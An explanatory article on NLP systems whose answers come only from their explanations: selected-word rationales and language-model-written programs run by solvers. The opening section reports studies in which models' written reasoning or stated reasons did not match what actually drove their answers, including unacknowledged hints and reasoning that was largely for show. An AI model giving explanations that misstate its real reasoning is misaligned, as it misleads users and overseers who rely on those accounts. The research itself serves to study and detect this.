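# Explanations that are faithful by construction: select-then-predict rationales and solver-executed programs

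## Faithful explanations and the idea of building them in

A machine-learning system is faithful by construction when it computes its answer only from its explanation. In most systems that explain their answers, a neural network produces the answer first, and the explanation comes afterwards from a second model, a scoring method, or the same network responding to a further question. In a faithful-by-construction system, one module first produces readable text, and another works out the answer from that text without access to the original input. Researchers in natural language processing have followed two main designs, in which the text is either a few words picked out of the input or a computer program.

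### Faithfulness and plausibility

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the answer. Its *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. (People who work on automatic summaries also use "faithful", for a text that stays true to its source document. That is a different property.)

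The distinction matters most when someone acts on the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a 2020 opinion paper, describes a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation sounds plausible but describes something that played no part in the prediction, the judge is arguably worse off than with the prediction alone, because the explanation may lead the judge to trust the prediction without good reason.

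People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its prediction, so their approval can only measure plausibility, however carefully they read. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from experiments, typically ones that change the input and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because an explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes and must leave things out. Barez and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to skip most internal steps, as long as it includes the factors that mattered causally and relates them correctly.

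An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-8B a list of fourteen television shows and asked it to pick two and write a short story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 of its responses, and the reason given in its written reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Fame may have played some part, but a reader who trusted the stated reason would have expected the model to pick the show wherever it appeared in the list.

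### Why the stated reason need not be the cause

When a system writes its explanation after its answer, the order of events already settles the matter. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes this arrangement as two steps, with x for the input, y for the answer and z for the explanation:

y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The model generates an answer from the input, then generates an explanation from the input and the answer. The answer is already fixed when the model generates the explanation, so changing the explanation would not change the answer. The explanation may be accurate, but nothing forces it to be. Barez and colleagues recount how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Researchers traced its internal activity and found that it partly uses a kind of lookup (something near 36 plus something near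 60). When they asked the model how it had got the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

A highlighting method gives each input word an importance score and colours the high scorers. The highlights may not be faithful, even though they come from the input itself, because modern language models mix information across positions. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out that the internal representation at one word's position may encode any or all of the other words, so a high score there need not mean that this word mattered.

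Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested four highlighting methods on five language models, using cases where they knew in advance what should be highlighted. For example, one passage falsely stated that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that then answers "Ankara" must have drawn on the passage, so a good method should highlight the passage's words. All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer, and when there were two passages, each method favoured either the earlier or the later one. Widely used methods that rely on gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes at each word) added little.

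Asking the model itself for the decisive word does not work much better, at least with older models. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, had two Tulu-2 models classify short texts and name the most important word, then blanked out that word and ran the classification again. Across three tasks, the answer changed in only 12 to 25 per cent of cases. The test is harsh, because a sentence's sentiment often rests on several words and stays clear when any one is removed. It is fairer to compare the models' picks with the most influential single word, which the researchers found by blanking each word in turn. Removing that word changed the answer in 30 to 34 per cent of a sample of sentiment examples. Removing the word the models named changed it in 12 to 13 per cent of cases on the same task, less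 than half as often.

The most widely read explanations today are *chain-of-thought* texts, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Here the explanation does come first, and the model conditions on it. Sun writes the arrangement like this, with r for the reasoning:

r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

The weak point is that the last term still includes x, the question, so the model can compute the answer directly from it, whatever the written steps contain. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and found that 21.7 per cent nevertheless based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reports the model's computation.

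Several experiments show the shortcut in use. In one kind, researchers plant the answer in the prompt as a hint and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Barez and colleagues cite results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues add that such tests can overstate the problem.

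In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict the final answer from a partly written chain of thought. They compared it with another language model that saw only the text. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly call for recall, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the other model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates at which they gained accuracy was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. The written reasoning seems to contribute to the answer on hard problems and to be largely for show on easy ones.

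Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models choose whether to call an external tool. In some cases they could decode the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity along the direction that encoded the choice, the behaviour flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

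Self-explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and reports that models' explanations do help. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on behaviours chosen for being unexpected, and found that untrained models' explanations gave observers no advantage. Both results can hold, because stated reasons often carry information but fail in the unusual cases where people are most likely to ask for them.

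Unfaithful explanations are not easy to spot. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts judged more than 300 unfaithful, many of them attached to correct answers. They relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, since nobody can observe the underlying reasoning directly. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked a standard automatic test against those labels. The test deletes one step at a time and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer's probability shifts. It did worse than chance, tending to score unfaithful chains higher. They suggest the likely reason is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer without the missing step.

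### Training for faithfulness, or building for it

Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to use experiments on the model to train it until its explanations pass tests of faithfulness. Doi and colleagues blanked out words to find the influential ones, then trained the models to name them. Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts, reran the model to see whether its behaviour changed, and trained it to predict those outcomes. Both groups report uneven gains. The trained model still computes its answer as any other network does, and its explanation is only a report on that computation. Better training makes the report right more often, but a reader still can't be sure that any particular explanation is right.

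The other response is to design the system so that its answer can come only from the explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) did this for text classification by extracting short pieces of the input that suffice for the prediction. Jain and colleagues later simplified the training and described the result as faithful "by construction". For reasoning problems, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write its reasoning partly as code, which a deterministic program then executes. *Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic puzzles, using a logic engine to derive the answer.

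All of these systems share one form:

x → r → y, where r = f(x) and y = g(r)

The first stage, f, maps the input x to an *intermediate* r, and the second stage, g, maps r to the answer y. The formula for chain-of-thought has p(y | x, r), which becomes p(y | r) here because g takes only r as input. Two inputs that yield the same intermediate must therefore yield the same answer (or the same probabilities over answers, if g involves chance).

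In the select-then-predict design, the module f is a *selector*, which reads the whole input and chooses part of the text as the *rationale*. The module g is a *predictor*, which receives only the rationale and outputs the answer. (Papers also call the selector a generator or extractor, and the predictor an encoder or classifier.) Given the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I would go again", a selector might choose "the acting is superb", from which the predictor outputs "positive".

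In the solver-executed design, f is a *translator*, a language model that turns a question into a formal program, and g is a *solver*, a deterministic tool that runs the program. The solver can be an interpreter, a logic engine, a planner or a proof checker. Suppose tickets cost 12 euros, children pay half, and we want to know what two adults and three children owe. The translator might write `2 * 12 + 3 * 6`, and a Python interpreter returns 42.

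The value of these explanations depends partly on what their form guarantees. The form determines what information the second stage receives. A solver processes that information by published rules, but a predictor is usually a neural network, and knowing which words it received does not show how it used them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it.

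Building faithfulness into the design also has drawbacks. A predictor that receives only one phrase of a review has less information than a model given the full text, and a solver can't help with a question that nobody can write as a program.

In both designs, the first stage is ordinarily a neural network that reads the whole input, and the rationale or program it produces need not explain why it chose those words or wrote that code. If a two-stage system had chosen the television shows, the order of the list could have affected the final choice only through the rationale or program, but it could still have influenced which rationale or program the first stage produced.

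## Selecting words and predicting from them alone

In the select-then-predict design, a selector picks a few words from a text and a predictor computes the answer from those words. Lei and colleagues tested this design mainly on beer reviews from a website where users describe each beer in prose and rate its appearance, smell and other aspects from 0 to 5 stars. The system predicts these ratings. Reviewers often discuss one aspect at a time, so it is fairly clear what a good rationale for "appearance" would contain.

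### From review to label

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, illustrate the steps with a one-sentence review: "This beer poured out a beautiful clear dark gold color." Suppose we want to know whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The selector, a neural network, reads all ten words and gives each one a probability of staying in. From these probabilities it produces a mask, with 1 for a kept word and 0 for a hidden one. It might look like this:

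| This | beer | poured | out | a | beautiful | clear | dark | gold | color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neural networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. The software multiplies each word's vector by its mask value, so the vectors of kept words stay unchanged and those of hidden words become all zeros. The remaining words, "beautiful clear dark gold", are the rationale. The predictor, a second network, receives only the rationale and outputs "positive".

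The training data contain reviews and ratings but do not mark which words to keep, so the selector learns from how well the predictor infers the rating using only the selected words.

### The 2016 objective

Lei and colleagues gave every choice of words a cost, and trained both networks to make it small. For one review and one mask, the cost is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

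Here x is the review, y is the reviewer's actual rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and z is the mask, with value zₜ (1 or 0) at word t. The predictor, enc (short for "encoder"), uses the kept words to predict the rating enc(z, x). The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises length, since ‖z‖ is the number of kept words. The third penalises scattered selection, since the sum is the number of places where the mask switches between keeping and hiding. The researchers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by hand.

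In the beer experiments λ₁ was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, the penalties for four possible masks of the ten-word review are:

| Kept words | Words kept | Switches | Length penalty | Scatter penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful clear dark gold | 4 | 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| beer, beautiful, dark, color | 4 | 7 | 0.0012 | 0.0042 | 0.0054 |
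| the whole sentence | 10 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for the scattered choice is more than twice the penalty for the phrase, although both keep four words. An empty rationale has no penalty, so its total loss is just the prediction error. Suppose the reviewer gave 4.5 stars, or 0.9. If the predictor outputs 0.85 from the phrase, the error term is 0.0025 and the total loss is 0.0049. With no words as input, the predictor has to output the same number for every beer. If that number is 0.7, the error term alone is 0.04, so keeping the phrase gives a much lower loss.

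The selector outputs probabilities, which allow many different masks, so training minimises the average cost over all of them:

min over θₑ, θ_g of Σ over (x, y) in D of E[cost(z, x, y)], with z ~ gen(x)

The selector is written gen, for "generator", and z ~ gen(x) means the mask z is drawn at random from the selector's probabilities. E is the average over such draws, D is the set of training reviews, and θₑ and θ_g are the weights of the predictor and the selector. The training is joint because it adjusts both sets of weights to minimize the same objective.

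Later researchers mostly kept the scatter penalty and changed the length penalty. Jain and colleagues apply no length penalty until the rationale exceeds a set length. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, use the form that is now most common, λ₁ |‖z‖/l − s|, where l is the number of words in the text and s is the target share of words to keep, such as 15 per cent. This form also penalizes keeping too few words, or none.

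### Why the choice is hard to learn

Neural networks normally learn by gradients. The software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. This doesn't work through a mask, because each mask value is either 0 or 1. If a small change in the selector raises the probability of keeping "gold" from 0.62 to 0.63, the value drawn for "gold" almost always stays the same. The predictor's input then stays the same too, and the gradient is zero. The software also can't try every mask, because a ten-word sentence has 1,024 possible masks and a beer review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³.

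The two networks also depend on each other. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs sensible rationales to become competent. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) notes that early in training, the predictor may adapt too quickly to the near-random words that an untrained selector supplies. Training then does little to push the selector toward better ones.

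**Sampling.** Lei and colleagues used a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It takes the gradient of the mask's probability, which changes smoothly, instead of the gradient of the mask. Write p(z | x) for the probability that the selector gives to mask z. The average cost is the sum of p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y) over all masks, and the selector's weights affect only p. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, the gradient is

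∇E[cost] = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∇log p(z | x)]

The right-hand side is again an average over masks, so the software can estimate it from a few randomly drawn masks. It then lowers the probability of the high-loss masks more than that of the low-loss ones.

The estimate is noisy because each mask gets a single loss for all its words. If a mask keeps "beautiful" and "out" and the prediction is good, both words get credit, and it takes many more draws to learn which one helped. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 system with BERT, a pre-trained language model common in text classification, and ran it five times on film-review sentences, changing only the random seed. The runs scored from 0.49 to 0.83 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The system also tended to end up selecting the whole text or none of it.

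**Softening the choice.** Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything between. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the software computes the mask value in three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

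z = min(1, max(0, t))

The number u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first line turns it into a draw from a distribution whose shape depends on a and b. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1. The third sets every value below 0 to exactly 0 and every value above 1 to exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z ≈ 0.58, and u = 0.9 gives z = 1. Over many draws, the word is removed 16 per cent of the time and kept at full strength 21 per cent of the time.

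All the randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the network. For a given u, a small change in a or b moves z slightly whenever z lies strictly between 0 and 1, so each such word gets its own gradient. The probability that a word gets 0 also has an exact formula, so the software can compute the rationale's expected length without sampling. Bastings and colleagues used this to set a target length, such as 7 per cent of the text, and let training adjust the penalty weight until the selection met it.

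In exchange, a word may reach the predictor at partial strength, even after training. Words with a mask value of 0 are still removed entirely, but a highlighted word may have been scaled to 0.58 of its normal size, which plain highlighting does not show.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues removed the discrete choice from gradient training. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains its networks one after another.

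FRESH starts with a *support model*, an ordinary BERT classifier trained to predict the label from the full text, and uses it only to score words. One version takes the scores from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the summary vector that the classifier uses. Another takes them from gradients.

An *extractor* then cuts the text down, usually by a fixed rule. Suppose the support model scores the beer review like this:

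| This | beer | poured | out | a | beautiful | clear | dark | gold | color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

If the rationale is limited to three words, the "top-k" rule keeps the three highest-scoring words wherever they appear, here "beautiful", "gold" and "color". The "contiguous" rule keeps the three consecutive words with the highest total score, "beautiful clear dark". Jain and colleagues set the rationale length to match human annotations where these existed, and to 20 per cent of the text otherwise.

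Finally, a new BERT classifier trains on the selected words, paired with the original labels. It never receives a full text, in training or in use. No gradient has to pass through the selection, because the selection is finished before this classifier's training begins. When attention scores were used to select the words, repeated runs on the film-review sentences scored between 0.80 and 0.82.

The extractor can also be a tagger, a network that learns to reproduce the rule's choices word by word. Using a tagger did not improve results by itself, but a tagger can also learn from human annotations. Adding these annotations helped slightly on abstracts of medical trials but not on a reading-comprehension task.

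The system's explanations are faithful even when a word with a high attention score did not matter to the support model, because the support model's answer is not used. The answer comes from the final classifier, which sees only the selected words. Poor scores lead to a poor selection and more mistakes, but the classifier still bases its answers on the words shown, as it would even if they were chosen at random.

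For the same reason, the standard leaves much unexplained. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier uses it. The scores might have explained the selection, but they are the part of the system that does not have to be faithful.

#### A small user study

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people could predict labels from the rationales, as the predictor does. They used 100 film reviews and 100 items from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset where the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. Three crowd workers read each rationale, chose a label, and rated their confidence and the text's readability. The table shows the share of items for which the majority label was correct.

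| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 2016 method, contiguous | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 2016 method, scattered | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Random, contiguous | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The workers found contiguous rationales easier to read. Even from random stretches of film reviews, they reached 84 per cent accuracy, probably because the stretches were long (about 30 per cent of reviews that average over 700 words) and because opinions appear throughout a review. On reading comprehension, the best FRESH rationales beat random stretches by only four points, which could easily be chance with 100 items. The study supports the modest claim that people can read these rationales and often reach the right label from them.

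### Agreement with human annotation

Most researchers judge rationales by comparing them with passages marked by people. The beer data include 994 reviews in which annotators labelled each sentence with the aspects it covers. Lei and colleagues counted a selected word as correct if it appeared in a sentence about the right aspect, and reported precision, the percentage of selected words that were correct. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test. The systems selected 13 or 14 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two aspects.

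| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures did much to establish the design, but the test is lenient. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", and a system isn't penalized for leaving out most of that sentence. A high score therefore shows that the selector found the right topic, but not that it found the reason for the rating.

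The choice of training data also helped. Ratings of different aspects of a beer had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so a selector could predict a beer's smell quite well from remarks about its taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. They left taste out of the test because its correlation with the overall rating stayed above 50 per cent.

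More recent scores are lower. When Liu and colleagues reran the 2016 framework on beer appearance, 75.0 per cent of the selected words were in the annotated passages (the precision), and the selection covered 59.7 per cent of those passages. For hotel reviews, precision was 41.0 per cent on service and 28.1 per cent on cleanliness. The beer figures are not directly comparable with those of 2016 because the later experiment used positive and negative labels, a different network and about 34,000 training reviews. The hotel scores were also limited by how many words the systems selected. For cleanliness, annotators marked only 8.9 per cent of the words as relevant and the systems selected about 15 per cent, so precision could not have reached 60 per cent.

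Dai and Goebel object to scoring rationales by their agreement with human annotators. They imagine a system that predicts cancer from a radiology report because the hospital's name happens to be correlated with cancer in the training data. A rationale consisting of the hospital's name would score zero against annotators who had marked the symptoms, yet it would be faithful, and readers could see from it that they shouldn't trust the prediction. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and Dai and Goebel are right that it should not be used to measure faithfulness. They prefer to measure how accurate the predictions are when the rationale is restricted to a certain length, though they acknowledge that a selector and predictor can score well on this measure by developing a private code.

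### The line of work in 2025 and 2026

Joint training is still the usual approach, but Gumbel-Softmax has largely replaced REINFORCE. In the version that Dai and Goebel use, the selector gives each word one score for keeping it and one for hiding it. The software adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher, so the predictor gets a mask of zeros and ones, and each word is either fully visible or hidden. To compute gradients, the software treats this choice as a smooth function of the scores, which makes the gradients approximate.

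Stronger language models have not automatically brought better rationales. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the 2016 framework on the smell aspect of beer reviews. The framework's F1 score for overlap with human annotation was 41.8 to 44.9 out of 100 with small recurrent networks and 32.0 with BERT. They attribute the drop to how pre-trained models mix information between words, which makes the vectors for different words in a sentence so similar by the last layer that the selector has trouble telling them apart. They address this by using one model's earlier layers as the selector and its later layers as the predictor, and by dropping irrelevant words along the way. Dai and Goebel later got accurate predictions from short BERT rationales on film reviews, but they did not measure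 overlap with annotation, so we cannot tell from their result whether the problem remains.

Liu and colleagues found that prediction error is a poor training signal for the selector once it has picked some of the relevant words. If a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much, either remark is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other hardly lowers the error. In their tests on beer reviews, the gains slowed once about 60 per cent of the words shown to the predictor came from the human-annotated passage. They therefore trained the selector to pick words from which the predictor computes a long vector, instead of words that reduce the prediction error. On beer appearance, this raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.7.

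Dai and Goebel found that the chicken-and-egg problem is worse in smaller networks. To reduce it, they first train a large select-then-predict system, then train a small one to match its predictions and the probability it gives to selecting each word. With about 10 per cent of the text selected, this raised the accuracy of the smallest BERT model they tried from 86.3 to 89.2 per cent on film reviews. The method also works on images, with small square patches in place of words.

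Progress on agreement with people has been uneven. Brinner and Zarrieß compared several systems on film reviews, where random selection scored 0.316, the 2016 design scored 0.516, and four later select-then-predict variants scored between 0.384 and 0.483. On scientific abstracts with ten possible labels, the 2016 design scored 0.272, compared with 0.220 for random selection.

Brinner and Zarrieß's own system did best on both sets, with 0.567 on the film reviews, but it gives up the design's central feature, predicting from the selected words alone. One network classifies the full text and also produces a mask, and training adjusts the mask until the network would give the same label from the kept words. They argue that such a rationale explains the classification instead of determining it. But words outside the mask can still affect the label, so the rationale again describes a computation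 that used the whole text.

The same issue arises with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model from 2024, which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to output a label followed by a supporting quotation. It scored below their own system on beer appearance (60.2 against 72.7) and above it on hotel service (53.3 against 48.6). The scores show that a language model can find relevant passages about as well as a dedicated selector. But because the model writes the label first, the label cannot have come from the quotation.

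*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage between selection and prediction. The system selects a span, converts it into scores for a small set of concepts, and predicts the label from those scores. A user can change a concept's score and see whether the label changes. However, the vectors it converts come from a language model that has already processed the full text, so the vector for a selected word may carry information about unselected ones. An optional shortcut also feeds that model's output directly to the final classifier.

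## Translating a question into a program that a solver runs

In the solver-executed design, the translator writes a program and the solver runs it, so a reader who knows the programming language can check how the answer follows from the program.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the method of Lyu and colleagues, needs no special training. They prompted Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with six to ten worked examples, each a question followed by a program. Given a new question, the model writes a program for it.

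### A worked example in Python

Each program mixes comments in English with lines of code. The comments break the question into smaller ones and record, for each, which earlier answers it depends on and which words support it. Suppose again that tickets cost 12 euros, children pay half, and we want to know what two adults and three children owe. In this format, the translator might write:

```python
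# 1. What does one adult pay? (independent, support: ["tickets cost 12 euros"])
adult_price = 12
# 2. What does one child pay? (depends on 1, support: ["children pay half"])
child_price = adult_price / 2
# 3. What do the adults owe? (depends on 1, support: ["two adults"])
adults_total = 2 * adult_price
# 4. What do the children owe? (depends on 2, support: ["three children"])
children_total = 3 * child_price
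# 5. Final answer: What do they all owe? (depends on 3 and 4, support: [])
answer = adults_total + children_total
```

The label "independent" marks a sub-question that does not depend on the answer to an earlier one. The support can also be outside knowledge, such as the number of days in a week.

A Python interpreter then runs the code from top to bottom. It skips every line that begins with #, so the comments help the reader but don't affect the answer. The variables take these values:

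| adult_price | child_price | adults_total | children_total | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 24 | 18.0 | 42.0 |

The number 42 does not appear in the program, and the language model does nothing after it writes the last line. If it had written `child_price = adult_price`, the interpreter would have returned 60, and a reader could have found the faulty line.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a version in which the model writes 40 programs for each question. The system runs them all and keeps the most common answer, along with a program that produced it. That program computes the answer, but it doesn't show that the system kept the answer because other programs agreed on it.

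### Family relations and household requests

Python suits arithmetic, but other questions call for other languages and solvers. One set of puzzles tells short stories about relatives. In one story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives soon afterwards. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. The translator extracts two relations from the story and links them:

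```
relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son
relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter
relation(Vincent, Gabrielle) = relation(Vincent, Dorothy) @ relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle)
```

The solver has a fixed table of transitivity rules, which give the result of combining two relations. The entry for son @ daughter is "grandson", because the son of one's daughter is one's grandson. For longer stories, the solver applies the rules repeatedly. The examples in the prompt need two or three steps, and the test puzzles need up to ten.

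Since the table comes from earlier researchers, the translator can get a relation wrong but can't change how relations combine. But the rules simplify family relationships. As Lyu and colleagues point out, the grandmother of someone's child may be that person's mother or mother-in-law.

For a kitchen robot, the answer is a list of actions. When a user asks for something to eat that isn't sweet, the translator writes a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems:

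```
(:goal (exists (?s - snack)
   (and (not (is-sweet ?s))
        (at ?s user))))
```

In English, the goal is for some snack that is not sweet to be with the user. The solver here is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. The robot can find, pick and put, so the plan might be to find the crisps, pick them up, find the user and put the crisps down. The goal doesn't specify which snack to bring or what steps to take, so the planner has to work out both.

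### The same structure, built for accuracy

Two other groups published nearly the same design in late 2022, and their aim was to get more answers right. *PAL* (Program-Aided Language Models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) both had a language model write Python and an interpreter run it.

Both groups started from the observation that language models of the time often set up a calculation correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a model that gets each addition right 90 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 50 in a row right. Gao and colleagues replaced numbers in school mathematics problems with much larger ones, then compared the model's chain-of-thought for the two versions of 25 problems. In 16 cases the written steps were nearly identical, which suggests that the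 arithmetic was the main difficulty. Both groups found that using Python for the arithmetic improved accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues wanted explanations that people could trust, so they added the structured sub-questions and extended the method beyond Python. But the link between program and answer is the same in all three systems, because it depends on which module computes the answer, not on the designers' goals.

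Chen and colleagues, whose work aimed to improve accuracy, found that when they gave the model instructions but no examples, it sometimes did its reasoning in the comments and left little for the code to compute. They discouraged this by making the # character less likely to appear in the output.

### Facts that the translator supplies

The ticket question contains every number its program needs. "Would a pear sink in water?", another question that Lyu and colleagues use, contains none. The translator first writes in English that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and that water has a density of 1. It then restates these as facts in Datalog, a language for facts and rules, and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser:

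```
Has_density("pear", 0.6).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("pear", density1),
            Has_density("water", density2),
            density1 > density2.
```

The Datalog engine compares 0.6 with 1 and returns no. Its entire input came from the language model. If the model had given the pear a density of 1.1, the engine would have returned yes, and its computation would have been just as correct.

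Much of the reasoning can happen before the solver starts, as in Gao and colleagues' vegetable-counting example. The question lists two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, a cabbage and two onions among chairs, tables and fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The program lists the five kinds of vegetable with their quantities, and Python adds these up to get 7. The hard part for a computer is knowing which items are vegetables, and the translator decided this when it wrote the list.

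Such facts can be wrong. Lyu and colleagues describe a question about whether the largest city in New Mexico is also known as Yootó. The translator correctly identified the city as Albuquerque but gave Yootó as another name for it, when Yootó is a name for Santa Fe. An ordinary chain of thought might contain the same mistake, but a reader could not tell whether it had influenced the answer. With a program, the reader can trace that influence and look the fact up, although the program doesn't explain why the model produced the false statement.

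### Logic-LM, and programs that fail to run

*Logic-LM* divides the work into three stages: formulating the problem, solving it and interpreting the result. In the first, a language model writes the problem in a formal language. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, it gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and turns "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" into `blue_book > yellow_book`. In the second, one of four solvers works on the result:

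| Kind of problem | Solver | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from facts and rules | Pyke | Applies the rules to known facts to derive new ones |
| Logic with "all" and "some" | Prover9 | Tries to prove the conclusion from the premises |
| Putting things in order | python-constraint | Searches for values that meet every condition |
| Puzzles from law-school admission tests | Z3 | Tests whether a set of conditions can all hold together |

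The third stage turns the solver's output back into an ordinary answer. If the solver returns convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3, the answer might be that the convertible is the oldest. Fixed rules can often do this conversion, but Logic-LM can also use a language model.

Using a language model to turn a program's output into the final answer can weaken the link between program and answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Lyu and colleagues have Python compute a number, then give a language model the question, the options and the number, and ask for the closest option. Chen and colleagues do something similar when an answer needs converting, for example from "2.05 hours after 11 o'clock" to a clock time. Because the model receives the question again, it could in principle answer without using the number, as in ordinary chain-of-thought. A few more lines of code could pick the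 nearest option or convert the time without that risk.

#### Repair and fallback

A formal program with a syntax error won't run. Logic-LM can then return the program to the language model, along with the solver's error message and some examples of common errors and their fixes. The model rewrites the program, and the cycle repeats until the program runs or the system reaches a set limit. This process doesn't catch a program that runs but misstates the problem, because such a program produces no error message.

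Repair helped less on harder material. On the law-school puzzles, 32.6 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran at first, and 39.8 per cent ran after repair. When a program does not run, Logic-LM falls back on chain-of-thought and lets the language model answer directly. With r for the program and r′ for the written reasoning, the system becomes:

y = g(r) if the program runs

y ~ p(y | x, r′) if it does not

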